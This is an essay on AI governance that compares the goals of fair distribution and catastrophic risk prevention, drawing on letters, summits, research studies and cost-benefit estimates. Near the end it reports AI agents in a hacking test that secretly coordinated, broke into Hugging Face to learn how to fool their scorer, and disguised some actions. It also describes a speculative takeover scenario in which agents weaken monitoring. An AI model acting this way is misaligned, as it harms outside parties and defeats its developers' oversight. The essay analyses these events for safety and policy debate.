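# Fair distribution and catastrophic risk in AI governance: where the two goals conflict and where they agree

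## The two goals and how they came to be set against each other

AI governance is the set of laws, company policies, technical standards and international agreements meant to steer how artificial intelligence is developed and used. Most of it has two aims, distributive equity and reducing catastrophic risk. *Distributive equity* is fairness in who receives AI's benefits, who bears its harms and who has a say, both within countries and between them. *Catastrophic risk* is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control, for example from an engineered pandemic, a very large cyberattack or an AI system that its developers can no longer stop. Existential risk is the narrower chance of a catastrophe that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Few people reject either aim, but people disagree about which should come first when money, attention or political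 will is limited, and about whether measures for one damage the other.

In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a typical equity policy, a $3 billion Global Fund for AI. The fund would pay for digital skills, data and affordable computing power so that every country has at least some AI capacity of its own, according to the South Centre, a policy institute run by developing countries. The standard policy against catastrophe is safety testing, in which evaluators check whether a powerful model could, for example, help a user make a biological weapon, ideally before the public gets access to it. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) reports that leaders from ten countries and the European Union discussed such testing in November 2023 with industry leaders from ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

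Much of the argument is about who can get the technology, and three terms come up constantly. *Compute* is the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, or the amount of calculation they supply. A *frontier model* is at or near the highest capability reached so far. A model has *open weights* if its developer has published its numerical parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The developer cannot take it back afterwards.

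### The letters of 2023

Researchers had argued about these priorities for years before the public noticed. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that eventually drew 31,810 signatures. The signatories asked all AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. Labs and independent experts were to use the pause to write shared safety protocols. The signatories also wanted regulators to track large pools of compute and lawmakers to establish liability for harm that AI causes. Their worries ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

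The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Within days, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who had written that paper, accused the signatories of fearmongering and hype in their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They traced the letter to longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh very heavily in moral decisions today, and called that view a dangerous ideology. They said the letter addressed none of the harms already under way: exploited workers, stolen data, a flood of synthetic media, and power concentrated in a few hands. They asked for rules that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs and hold them accountable for what their products do. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the statement, told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*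 that ignoring present harm was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

"None" was too strong, because the signatories had asked for liability and for watermarks on synthetic media, and Gebru and colleagues themselves endorsed the watermarks. Models have also become far more capable since, which weakens the charge of hype. The complaint about workers and data stands, because the letter contains nothing on either. Both sides agreed, almost word for word, that unelected technology leaders should not make these decisions, but they disagreed about who should, as well as about which harms matter. The signatories turned to regulators and independent experts, while Gebru and colleagues wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as gig workers, traumatized content moderators and migrants under digital border surveillance.

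A second public statement followed on 30 May. More than 350 researchers and executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, signed a single sentence declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi 2023, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). Critics who already held that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms could now point to the signatures of people building the technology.

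### From Bletchley Park to Geneva

Governments took up catastrophic risk first. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the meeting's purpose as finding next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration also mentions fairness and bias, and one sentence welcomes policies that help developing countries build AI capacity. But the agenda at the end has two items, shared evidence about the risks of frontier AI and national policies in response to them, and neither addresses equity.

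The series continued with the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. "Safety" was dropped from the title after the first meeting. New Delhi was the first of the four summits held in the Global South, the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. The South Centre reports that 92 countries had signed the New Delhi declaration by March 2026. The first of its seven themes is "democratising AI resources", and "secure and trusted AI" is one of the other six. Companies had discussed testing models for danger at Bletchley, but in New Delhi frontier developers promised to study how people use AI and to evaluate their models across more languages and cultures.

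On 6–7 July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew and two co-writers reviewed the delegations' statements in *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). They identified universal access to the technology as the one recurring theme on which states might deliver commitments. They found very little in the statements about where states could work to keep AI from endangering peace or security.

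Who attended probably explains much of this. A meeting of 28 countries that includes most of the leading developers will discuss the harm those developers might cause. When nearly 170 states meet, most of them build no frontier models and worry about being left without them. The South Centre complains that recent high-level AI events have sidelined many developing countries' priorities.

The programme still covered catastrophic risk. Guterres opened the Dialogue with four priorities, and safety came first, ahead of human rights, capacity and transparency, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). The UN's new scientific panel on AI, which has forty experts, presented a preliminary report the same day and warned that safeguards were falling behind the technology. One of the panel's two chairs is Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who had signed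 the pause letter. According to Joris de Mooij in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the breadth that gives the forum its legitimacy also makes agreement on substance harder. He also notes that the protection of children, which belongs to neither goal in particular, was a recurring theme. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

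### How little the research fields engage with each other

The letters made "AI ethics" and "AI safety" seem like two opposed research communities. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) checked that impression against 3,555 papers. Their ethics corpus contains all 1,775 papers from the field's two main conferences since 2018. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they built a corpus of 1,780 papers by adding papers and preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to an existing collection.

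They scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. *Engagement* measures how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions, and *integration* measures how far it combines the two fields' concerns in one framework. Counting scores of 3 and 4 as high and lower scores as low gives four modes, one for each combination of high and low. They had full texts for all but 19 papers, and those with full texts were divided among the modes as follows.

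| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | low | high | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 1.48% | 0.34% |

Across both fields, 95.4% of papers fall under disengagement. Open confrontation is over four times as common among ethics papers as among safety papers, but that is 26 papers against 6. The direction fits what Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, had found in the literature: demands that the other side give up the limelight came overwhelmingly from ethics. (Häggström places himself mostly on the safety side.)

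A language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, did the scoring, so the percentages are only as reliable as its scores. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then scored 272 papers themselves: all 172 that the model had initially not classed as disengaged, and a random 100 that it had. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. It was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is middling at best. They next read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed and changed their own scores where the reasons persuaded them. This raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62, but the later figures are not an independent check. Because the sample included only 100 of the some 3,400 papers classed as disengaged, the model could also have missed a fair number of papers that do engage.

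Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to take up the dispute, but a paper can also score low because the dispute is irrelevant to its topic. Someone who writes about mislabelled training data, for example, has no particular reason to discuss social justice. The 95.4% figure does show that only a small minority took part in the public fight, at least in formal publications. The corpora leave out social media and forums such as LessWrong, where much of the fighting took place, and the ethics corpus has no journals, books or open statements. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also set aside "sociotechnical AI safety", a strand of work that draws on both fields, and the influence of funders and lobbying.

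Co-authorship gives a second measure. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller traced collaborations across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1% of them stayed within one field. But the study also reports, less prominently, that 51% of authors with at least two papers had published work that matched keywords from both fields.

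### Tendencies rather than camps

These studies sort papers by research field, but a person's field is a poor guide to which goal they put first. Ethics researchers work on privacy, copyright and the explanation of automated decisions, and much of that has little to do with distribution. Safety researchers do a good deal of work on ordinary reliability, which matters whether or not anyone fears a catastrophe. The main advocates of equity between countries are governments rather than researchers in either field, and they do not always share the ethicists' vocabulary. The Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, submitted a statement at Geneva that, according to EJIL: Talk!, contains no reference to human rights.

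The old labels "near-term" and "long-term" also wrongly suggest that the split is about time. Häggström wants to drop them because many experts now expect the decisive advances within years. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) observe in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* that discrimination will continue for the foreseeable future.

Bristow and colleagues call the two-camp picture a caricature. In the stereotype, one side cares about social harm, blames society and thinks AI is overhyped, while the other cares about extinction, looks for technical fixes and believes the hype. They do find some real differences. People nearer the safety end find it much more plausible that AI agents could escape human control, and they lean towards protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations. People nearer the ethics end give priority to those who already carry the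 heaviest burdens. But both groups doubt that the companies are committed to acting responsibly, worry about competitive pressure and support many of the same regulations. On other questions, such as whether open models are dangerous or whether AI companies' power is anti-democratic, opinion does not divide neatly in two. Bristow and colleagues rely on the literature and did not conduct a survey, so they cannot say how many people hold mixed views.

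Such people exist, and some organisations have also moved towards addressing both concerns. In October 2023, seven months after the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute joined the advocacy group Encode Justice in an open letter calling for three US policies against both current and future harms of AI. Häggström adds that fully understanding the quarrel requires considering a third party, the accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible and have little patience with either group's demands for restraint.

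People who do want restraint hold three main views about priority. The equity-first view is that AI governance should prioritize fair distribution and addressing harms already occurring. The catastrophe-first view is that it should prioritize preventing catastrophic risk. The joint view is that the two goals largely support each other and governments should pursue them through the same policies.

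## The case for putting fair distribution first

No single text sets out the equity-first view. Unions, antitrust lawyers, development researchers and digital-rights groups present versions of it, mostly in policy submissions and manifestos. Their shared argument is roughly as follows.

1. AI already does known harm, and most of it falls on people with little power.
2. The harm comes mainly from who owns and controls AI, so repairing individual systems will not end it.
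3. The people who set the priorities of AI governance are mostly not the people who bear AI's costs.
4. Governance should therefore begin by changing who benefits from AI and who controls it.

### Do the premises hold?

The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, has collected much of the evidence for the first premise. *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) draws on more than a decade of cases from hiring, banking, criminal justice and immigration enforcement, and describes AI as "predominantly used on us, not by us". An employer or a government agency buys a system, and the people it scores often do not know it exists and have no way to opt out or appeal. Some of the harm is physical. The institute's *A Roadmap for Action* describes a campaign in Memphis against a data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built near historically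 Black neighbourhoods, where the risks of cancer and asthma were already high.

Someone who worries more about catastrophe can accept all this and still object that a known harm is not necessarily a larger one, and that a pandemic would also hit the poor hardest. The best reply is that governments can act on documented harm today, often under existing laws. That is a good reason to act, but it does not show that present harm outweighs a small chance of an enormous loss.

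Brennan and colleagues also wrote that AI often fails at basic tasks and that it had no foreseeable profitable uses. Both claims are out of date. But they are right to add that their argument holds "whether or not the technology even works well". Software that screens job applicants cheaply and accurately gives an employer more power over them than software that keeps making mistakes.

For the second premise, Brennan and colleagues go back to about 2012, when it became clear that applying more data and compute to existing algorithms made models much better. A few companies that already had plenty of both used that lead to hire the best researchers and steer the field. Newer companies came to depend on them. Microsoft backs OpenAI, and Amazon and Google back Anthropic. Brennan and colleagues conclude that people should ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society, rather than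 whether ChatGPT is useful.

Many harms would continue under a different owner, however. Police forces and immigration agencies belong to the state, and a publicly owned system can discriminate as badly as a private one. Anyone with a small model and bad intentions can make sexual deepfakes, so wider access might well produce more of them. AI Now tacitly accepts this, because its programme includes bans on certain uses regardless of who owns the system. A weaker form of the premise is easier to defend, namely that ownership determines who can inspect a system, refuse it or obtain redress, even where ownership did not cause the harm.

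*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) provides international evidence for the third premise. By July 2025, sixteen parties had signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, the first binding treaty on AI. None was a Global Majority country (a term close in meaning to "Global South"), although five Latin American states had helped negotiate the treaty. In the United States, the complaint is about lobbying. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA AI action plan raises concerns over people rights amid regulatory rollback* cites a finding by the nonprofit Issue One that eight of the largest technology companies spent a combined $36 million on lobbying in 2025, or about $320,000 for each day that Congress sat.

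Participation has widened since then, at New Delhi and Geneva, but not all the new participants put fair distribution first. In *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) of AI Safety Asia, a non-governmental organisation, call for the UN to discuss catastrophic risk more. Governments in the South also don't always speak for the people AI harms. Those who put fair distribution first can answer that, although nearly 170 states went to Geneva, the same few companies and governments still decide what gets built.

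The weakest step is from these premises to the conclusion, because even if all three are true, it might make sense to prevent irreversible disasters first and redistribute later. Equity-first writers doubt that the redistribution would ever happen. Brennan and colleagues warn that opponents of concentrated power must take on the AI industry or "lose the end game". Once schools, hospitals and ministries run on a few companies' systems, leaving becomes expensive, and the companies have more money with which to resist. So this argument is also about irreversibility, which is why other people put catastrophe first. Its strength depends on whether control over AI would be harder to undo than earlier monopolies, some of which governments broke up.

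### Labour, development and dependence

People who accept the argument can still want very different policies. AI Now focuses on workers, consumers and local communities in the United States. Its roadmap builds on a "zero-trust" agenda from 2023. Under that agenda, regulators would enforce existing law vigorously, legislators would prefer simple bans to audit schemes, and companies would have to prove that their systems work and do no harm. The proposed bans cover emotion detection, the use of surveillance data to set prices or wages, AI denials of health insurance claims, and AI replacements for public school teachers.

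AI Now would also split the industry into layers. Cloud companies could not sell foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build applications on, and chip designers could not invest in AI developers. A company that trained a model on improperly obtained data would have to delete the model along with the data, as the US Federal Trade Commission has already required in several cases. These changes are unlikely without political pressure. In the AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy*, co-director Amba Kak says that policy levers will fail "unless power is built from below". Building that power will be difficult, since the roadmap describes union density in the technology sector as negligible.

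In July 2025 the AI Now Institute and more than 90 other organisations launched the People's AI Action Plan to counter the AI plan that President Trump was about to release. It is closer to a declaration of principles than a plan. The organisations call for public well-being, shared prosperity, a sustainable future and security for all, and each proposes its own policies. The Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Demands a People's AI Action Plan*, for instance, proposes blocking mergers, breaking up dominant firms and requiring them to sell compute without discrimination. Because the shared text is so general, the Writers Guild of America East and Friends of the Earth could both endorse it without having to choose between goals such as cheaper compute and fewer data centres.

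Okolo and Raji worry that most of the world has too little AI capacity. Only 27% of people in low-income countries and 37% of people in Africa have internet access, against 67% worldwide. An estimated 70% of children in low- and middle-income countries cannot read and understand a simple text by age ten. The United States has almost half the world's data centres, and training a leading model may cost a billion dollars by 2027. Okolo and Raji address most of their recommendations to Global Majority governments, urging them to train officials, build regional centres of expertise in cities such as Nairobi and Jakarta, issue "AI development bonds" and join technical standards bodies early enough to shape the standards. African governments have started to act. In April 2025, 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed a declaration on AI, with a proposed $60 billion fund to support it.

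The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), delivered in Geneva, calls AI "first and foremost a development issue". It says that countries that cannot build or govern AI risk depending on foreign systems, some of them trained on those countries' own national data.

Critics of extraction and dependence doubt that access alone would help. The Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition of civil-society groups from the Global South, warns of "adverse incorporation into the unequal AI paradigm" in its written submission to the UN, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). A country might gain connectivity and chatbots but have to give up its data, provide cheap labour and rent the product. The Forum prefers "frugal" models that suit local needs and use fewer resources.

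These groups differ widely on data centres. AI Now praises the local campaigns that led to pauses in construction in the Netherlands and in Chile, which is itself part of the Global South, whereas Okolo and Raji count the shortage of data centres among the barriers holding poorer countries back. The Forum's view of a data centre would probably depend on who owned it, where its water came from and whether the neighbours had agreed to it.

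### What the Southern coalitions demanded in July 2026

Three days before the Geneva dialogue opened, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance published a joint statement. The Forum has 45 member organisations and the Alliance has 26, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026). The two coalitions write in *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) that a handful of US and Chinese corporations control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity, while the South supplies labour, minerals, land, energy and water. AI use is concentrated too. Lean's *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (2026) cites an analysis by the think tank RAND in which US language models received about 93% of worldwide visits to the main sites in August 2025. The joint statement, which the member organisation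 CIPESA (2026) republished in full, makes five demands.

The coalitions' first demand is an end to "AI extractivism". Developers would have to follow the precautionary principle, under which a lack of proof that a product is dangerous does not justify going ahead with it. Under the Forum's submission, an independent body would require risk assessments before high-risk systems are released and audits afterwards. Governments would also have to agree on a global minimum standard for dignified work, which companies that hire data labellers and content moderators would have to meet. The Global South Alliance's *Priorities for the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) also include "robust labour protections". The joint statement does not specify pay or hours.

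Their next demand borrows a principle from climate law, "common but differentiated responsibilities". All countries share the duty to deal with a common problem, but those that did most to cause it, or are best able to act, must do more. For AI, rich states would have to pay for infrastructure and locally led models in the South, and change the trade, tax and intellectual property rules that the coalitions blame for moving wealth north. The coalitions do not name a sum. They have reason to expect resistance. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *No digital justice without fiscal justice* complained that a UN financing conference had just watered down its commitments on debt, tax cooperation and development finance to suit governments in the North.

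This principle is hard to apply to China. The coalitions count its companies among the dominant few, and Okolo and Raji report that it holds 69.7% of AI patents, compared with 14.2% for the United States. But in climate negotiations, China has the status of a developing country. The statement leaves open whether China would pay or receive.

The demand for corporate accountability is the most concrete. The coalitions want a worldwide halt to the trade and use of AI systems that seriously endanger human rights, such as spyware, social scoring, autonomous weapons and the remote recognition of people by their faces or other bodily traits. The halt would also apply to governments in the South that use these systems on their own citizens. The coalitions also want states to adopt a proposed UN treaty that would hold transnational corporations accountable for human rights violations and environmental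 damage in their supply chains. The treaty would bind only the states that join it, so it would achieve little against the largest AI companies unless the United States and China took part.

The coalitions want "development sovereignty", which would let each state set conditions on cross-border data flows to suit its own development, and they reject a single set of rules. Communities would also have a say in how others reuse their non-personal data, which might include soil surveys or traffic records. Trade negotiators would have to allow such conditions, and companies would have to bargain for data they now take freely. Existing law gives communities little help with this. Okolo and Raji count about 38 African countries whose data protection laws cover automated processing, but these laws protect only personal data. The coalitions' statement also gives no method for deciding who may speak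 for a community.

Finally, the coalitions want public compute through a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many governments fund together. A central hub would coordinate research centres in different places and give researchers from developing countries access to computing power. The Forum argues that governments would have to pay for it because private investors avoid projects with high risks and low returns. The coalitions think public compute is needed even with open models, because these models often run on servers that the same few corporations own.

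The Geneva meeting had no power to impose any of this. Afterwards, the two coalitions joined three others in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which contains recommendations for future sessions.

### Do warnings of catastrophe serve large companies?

Many writers who put fair distribution first think that talk of catastrophe is itself harmful. Amnesty International and other groups called future existential risks "a distraction" in the European Civic Forum's *AI as it is being developed is fuelling a global system* (2025). Researchers have tested in experiments whether such warnings draw attention away from present harm, but critics also make two claims about money.

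One argument is that warnings of catastrophe work as advertising, because investors want powerful products and a product that might end the world sounds powerful. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes this case against talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at nearly everything. AI Now adds that such fears feed an arms race with China and increasingly aggressive export controls. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* is harsher, describing claims of AGI as "a cover for abandoning the current social contract". AI Now supported its scepticism with a survey in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. That was in early 2025, and models have advanced a great deal since. If the systems really are that powerful, warnings about them are not just advertising.

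The other claim is that fear of catastrophe is used to justify rules that only large companies can meet. Suppose a licence and its required tests cost $5 million. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05% of its revenue on compliance, while one with $10 million would spend half. AI Now writes that audits and risk assessments have often "tended to further empower industry leaders".

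If this were the companies' strategy, they should be lobbying for licences and mandatory tests, and small competitors should lose ground wherever such rules come into force. But AI Now itself documents lobbying against regulation. The industry tried to have developers of general-purpose models exempted from the EU's AI Act, which would have left the duties with those who build on the models. It resisted disclosure rules in the United States, and in 2025 it sought a ten-year block on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1. Companies that expected regulation to protect them from competitors would hardly spend so much money trying to stop it. Individual companies may still differ, and Issue One's spending totals do not show what each one asked for.

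Catastrophe-first writers have several answers. Lawmakers can exempt small developers by applying the rules only above a compute threshold, an amount of training compute that only the largest projects reach. The 2023 pause letter asked the leading companies to stop training their next models, so it would have hurt them most. Some of the best-known warnings come from people who gave up industry jobs, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. AI Now is critical of such figures, saying that those most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. That may be a fair judgement of their careers, but it doesn't affect whether the warnings are true.

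AI Now also argues that talk of catastrophe helps companies look responsible without changing how they make money. Its example is the voluntary commitments that leading companies made to the Biden administration in 2023. A year later, the companies reported internal tests but could not show that these had reduced any risk. They had also concentrated on dangers such as bioweapons and ignored privacy, copyright and the exploitation of workers. The evidence fits this argument much better than it fits the theory about barriers to competitors. But the remedy would be binding rules, which many writers who put catastrophic risk first also want.

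### Where equity-first writers take extreme risk seriously

Several proponents of this view share some of the other side's concerns. AI Now would forbid foundation models in nuclear facilities, military systems and the allocation of power on electricity grids until they pass the tests that engineers apply to other safety-critical systems. The Forum cites the International AI Safety Report 2026 and wants binding duties in place of voluntary safety commitments, although it complains that a pro-industry approach dominates debates on safety. Chinasa Okolo helped write an earlier edition of the same report, in 2024.

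Bąk and colleagues also object that a few rich countries and companies run AI governance, and they want the UN to treat the knowledge of gig workers, migrants and abused women as evidence. They write that policymakers in Asia have been so busy keeping pace with foreign technology that they have barely begun to discuss catastrophic risk. They propose a permanent UN workstream on catastrophic risk, with members from every region and the power to commission independent technical assessments. Global Majority governments and researchers would help define the risks "rather than inherit them from frontier labs or Northern institutions".

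## The case for putting catastrophe first

Bąk and colleagues want the UN to discuss catastrophic risk more, while proponents of the catastrophe-first view want it at the top of the agenda, ahead of fair distribution. Most of them agree that biased hiring systems and unequal access to compute matter. But they argue that a large enough catastrophe would do more harm than all of AI's present injustices together, that nobody could repair it afterwards, and that very few people are working to prevent it. A country that falls behind in AI may catch up, and a court can compensate someone wrongly rejected by a hiring system. Neither is possible once everyone is dead or people have permanently lost control of AI, so they think anyone who cares about equity should want to prevent that first.

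Whether preventing catastrophe should come before fair distribution depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much a given effort would reduce the chance. It isn't enough to point out that fair distribution depends on survival, because so does everything else people spend money on, and nobody concludes that schools and hospitals should wait until the world is safe.

### Future generations, or only people now alive

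No disaster on this scale has ever happened, so we can't estimate its probability from past frequencies. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley take their main estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord. For the next hundred years, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%. Treating these risks as independent, Shulman and Thornley calculate at least a 17% chance over the century of an event that kills five billion people or more, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such an event in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

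The AI part of this is shakier than the rest, as they admit. It also relies on reading Ord's 10% as the chance of five billion deaths, but that figure covers any permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, which could include AI systems taking control and leaving most people alive.

As evidence of neglect, Shulman and Thornley put spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at under $100 million a year. This figure is based on an estimate for 2020 and is probably too low by now.

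Many people who put catastrophe first are longtermists. They argue that far more people could live in the coming millennia than are alive today, that their lives would probably be good, and that it is better if more good lives are lived. On this view, extinction would be overwhelmingly worse than a disaster that killed most people but let humanity recover.

Shulman and Thornley also want governments to do much more, but they think this argument would justify too much. If losing the future is overwhelmingly bad, even a tiny reduction in the risk is worth almost any sacrifice by people alive today. A government that acted on this reasoning might raise taxes on consumption, cut medical care and Social Security, and build underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilization. Voters would not put up with these policies, and Shulman and Thornley see moral objections to imposing them.

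Their alternative is the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already use for road safety. They consider a ten-year package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that costs less than $400 billion, and assume it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five billion of the world's nine billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that is an expected 181,500 lives saved.

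The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $7 million or more, based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. At that value, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year, because the benefit may come ten years after the cost, leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, so the package is worth buying even if benefits to future generations are ignored. Under assumptions Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable, including a half-percentage-point cut in risk, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

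The argument depends on the estimated 0.1-percentage-point reduction in catastrophic risk, which Shulman and Thornley defend as a low bar but cannot measure. AI safety and governance also account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs that they itemize. Most of the rest is for biosecurity, where the case is strongest. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 come about once a century, and preventing those would by itself justify the spending, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the benefit of preventing them.

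A cost-benefit test shows whether a measure's benefits exceed its costs. Many equity measures might pass too, so the test doesn't establish that preventing catastrophe should come first either. It also gives no extra weight to gains for people who are worse off.

### What a billion dollars buys

Suppose that $1 billion spent on AI safety lowers the chance of human extinction by 1 in 10,000. With 8.2 billion people alive, that saves 820,000 lives in expectation, at about $1,220 each. If the same money lowers the chance by only 1 in a million, it saves 8,200 lives at about $122,000 each.

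For comparison, the charity evaluator GiveWell, in *Our Top Charities*, puts the average cost per life saved at $3,500 to $5,500 for its four top-rated health programmes. Its largest grant so far, described in *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), provides $276 million for insecticide-treated bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell expects the nets to prevent 67,000 deaths, at a cost of about $4,100 per death prevented.

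| Cut in the chance of extinction from $1 billion | Expected lives saved | Cost per life | Compared with bed nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 820,000 | $1,220 | over three times as cheap |
| 1 in 34,000 | 241,000 | $4,100 | about equal |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,200 | $122,000 | about thirty times as expensive |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. GiveWell's estimate is uncertain too, but the middle half of its range for this grant spans a factor of just under four, while the table spans a factor of a hundred. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* also explains that it compared child deaths in households on either side of provincial borders, where one side had recently received nets and the other had not. No similar comparison can show what would have happened if the safety researchers had gone unfunded.

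Counting future people changes the result. Even a 1-in-a-million cut in extinction risk matches the nets if extinction would also prevent about 235 billion future lives, or roughly 1,800 years of births at today's rate. Longtermists expect far more future lives than that, so they have little doubt about the ranking. For everyone else, the ranking depends on the size of the cut, and the break-even point lies between the rows of the table.

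Shulman and Thornley's package costs more per life saved than bed nets. If $400 billion cuts the chance of five billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points, it saves five million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. With the half-point cut they prefer, the cost is $16,000 each. A donor who wants to save as many lives as possible should therefore buy nets first. But bed-net programmes could not absorb $400 billion (GiveWell expects to grant about $1 billion in total this year), and a government can fund both. Bed nets are also only a stand-in for helping the poor now. Nobody has worked out the cost per life saved of labour standards for data workers or of public compute, and advocates of these policies would say that saving lives isn't their main purpose.

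### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The attack made it much harder for critics to dismiss loss of control as a thought experiment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

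OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents a hacking test. Each had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. An estimated 30–40% of the programs could not be broken into this way, which the test's designers had not intended. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

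The agents already had the answers before the attack, having worked out within hours a general method for producing the hidden strings. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the strings, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Some risked failing their own tests to gain information for the group. About 7% of the transcripts contain actions that the agents had disguised, all in small trials. OpenAI didn't know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

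This incident is strong evidence for part of the catastrophe-first argument. It shows that agents can pursue an aim nobody gave them, cooperate by the hundreds against their instructions, and damage outsiders before their developer notices. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

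The incident is much weaker evidence about catastrophe. The agents were trying to pass a test, and where they disguised their actions, they did so to deceive the scorer rather than people. About 95% of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on a public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual filters against hacking switched off for the test. The investigation did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The incident also provides no evidence about engineered pandemics.

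Cotra, one of the investigators, draws a more alarming conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Cotra's personal view is that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In Cotra's scenario, agents keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, draw newer models into it and weaken the monitoring. The company hands them more and more of its work, until they control the development of later systems on which governments and armies depend. Cotra thinks agents will probably be capable of the first step within six months.

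The July agents showed large-scale cooperation and an interest in tampering with records. There is no evidence yet for the later steps, such as staying hidden from human investigators for months or passing an aim on to new models. Nobody knows how hard those steps are, so "50%" has no clear meaning. But Cotra is right that agents better at hiding would leave fewer warnings, so a year with few warnings would not be very reassuring.

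### A ban and a plan for non-proliferation

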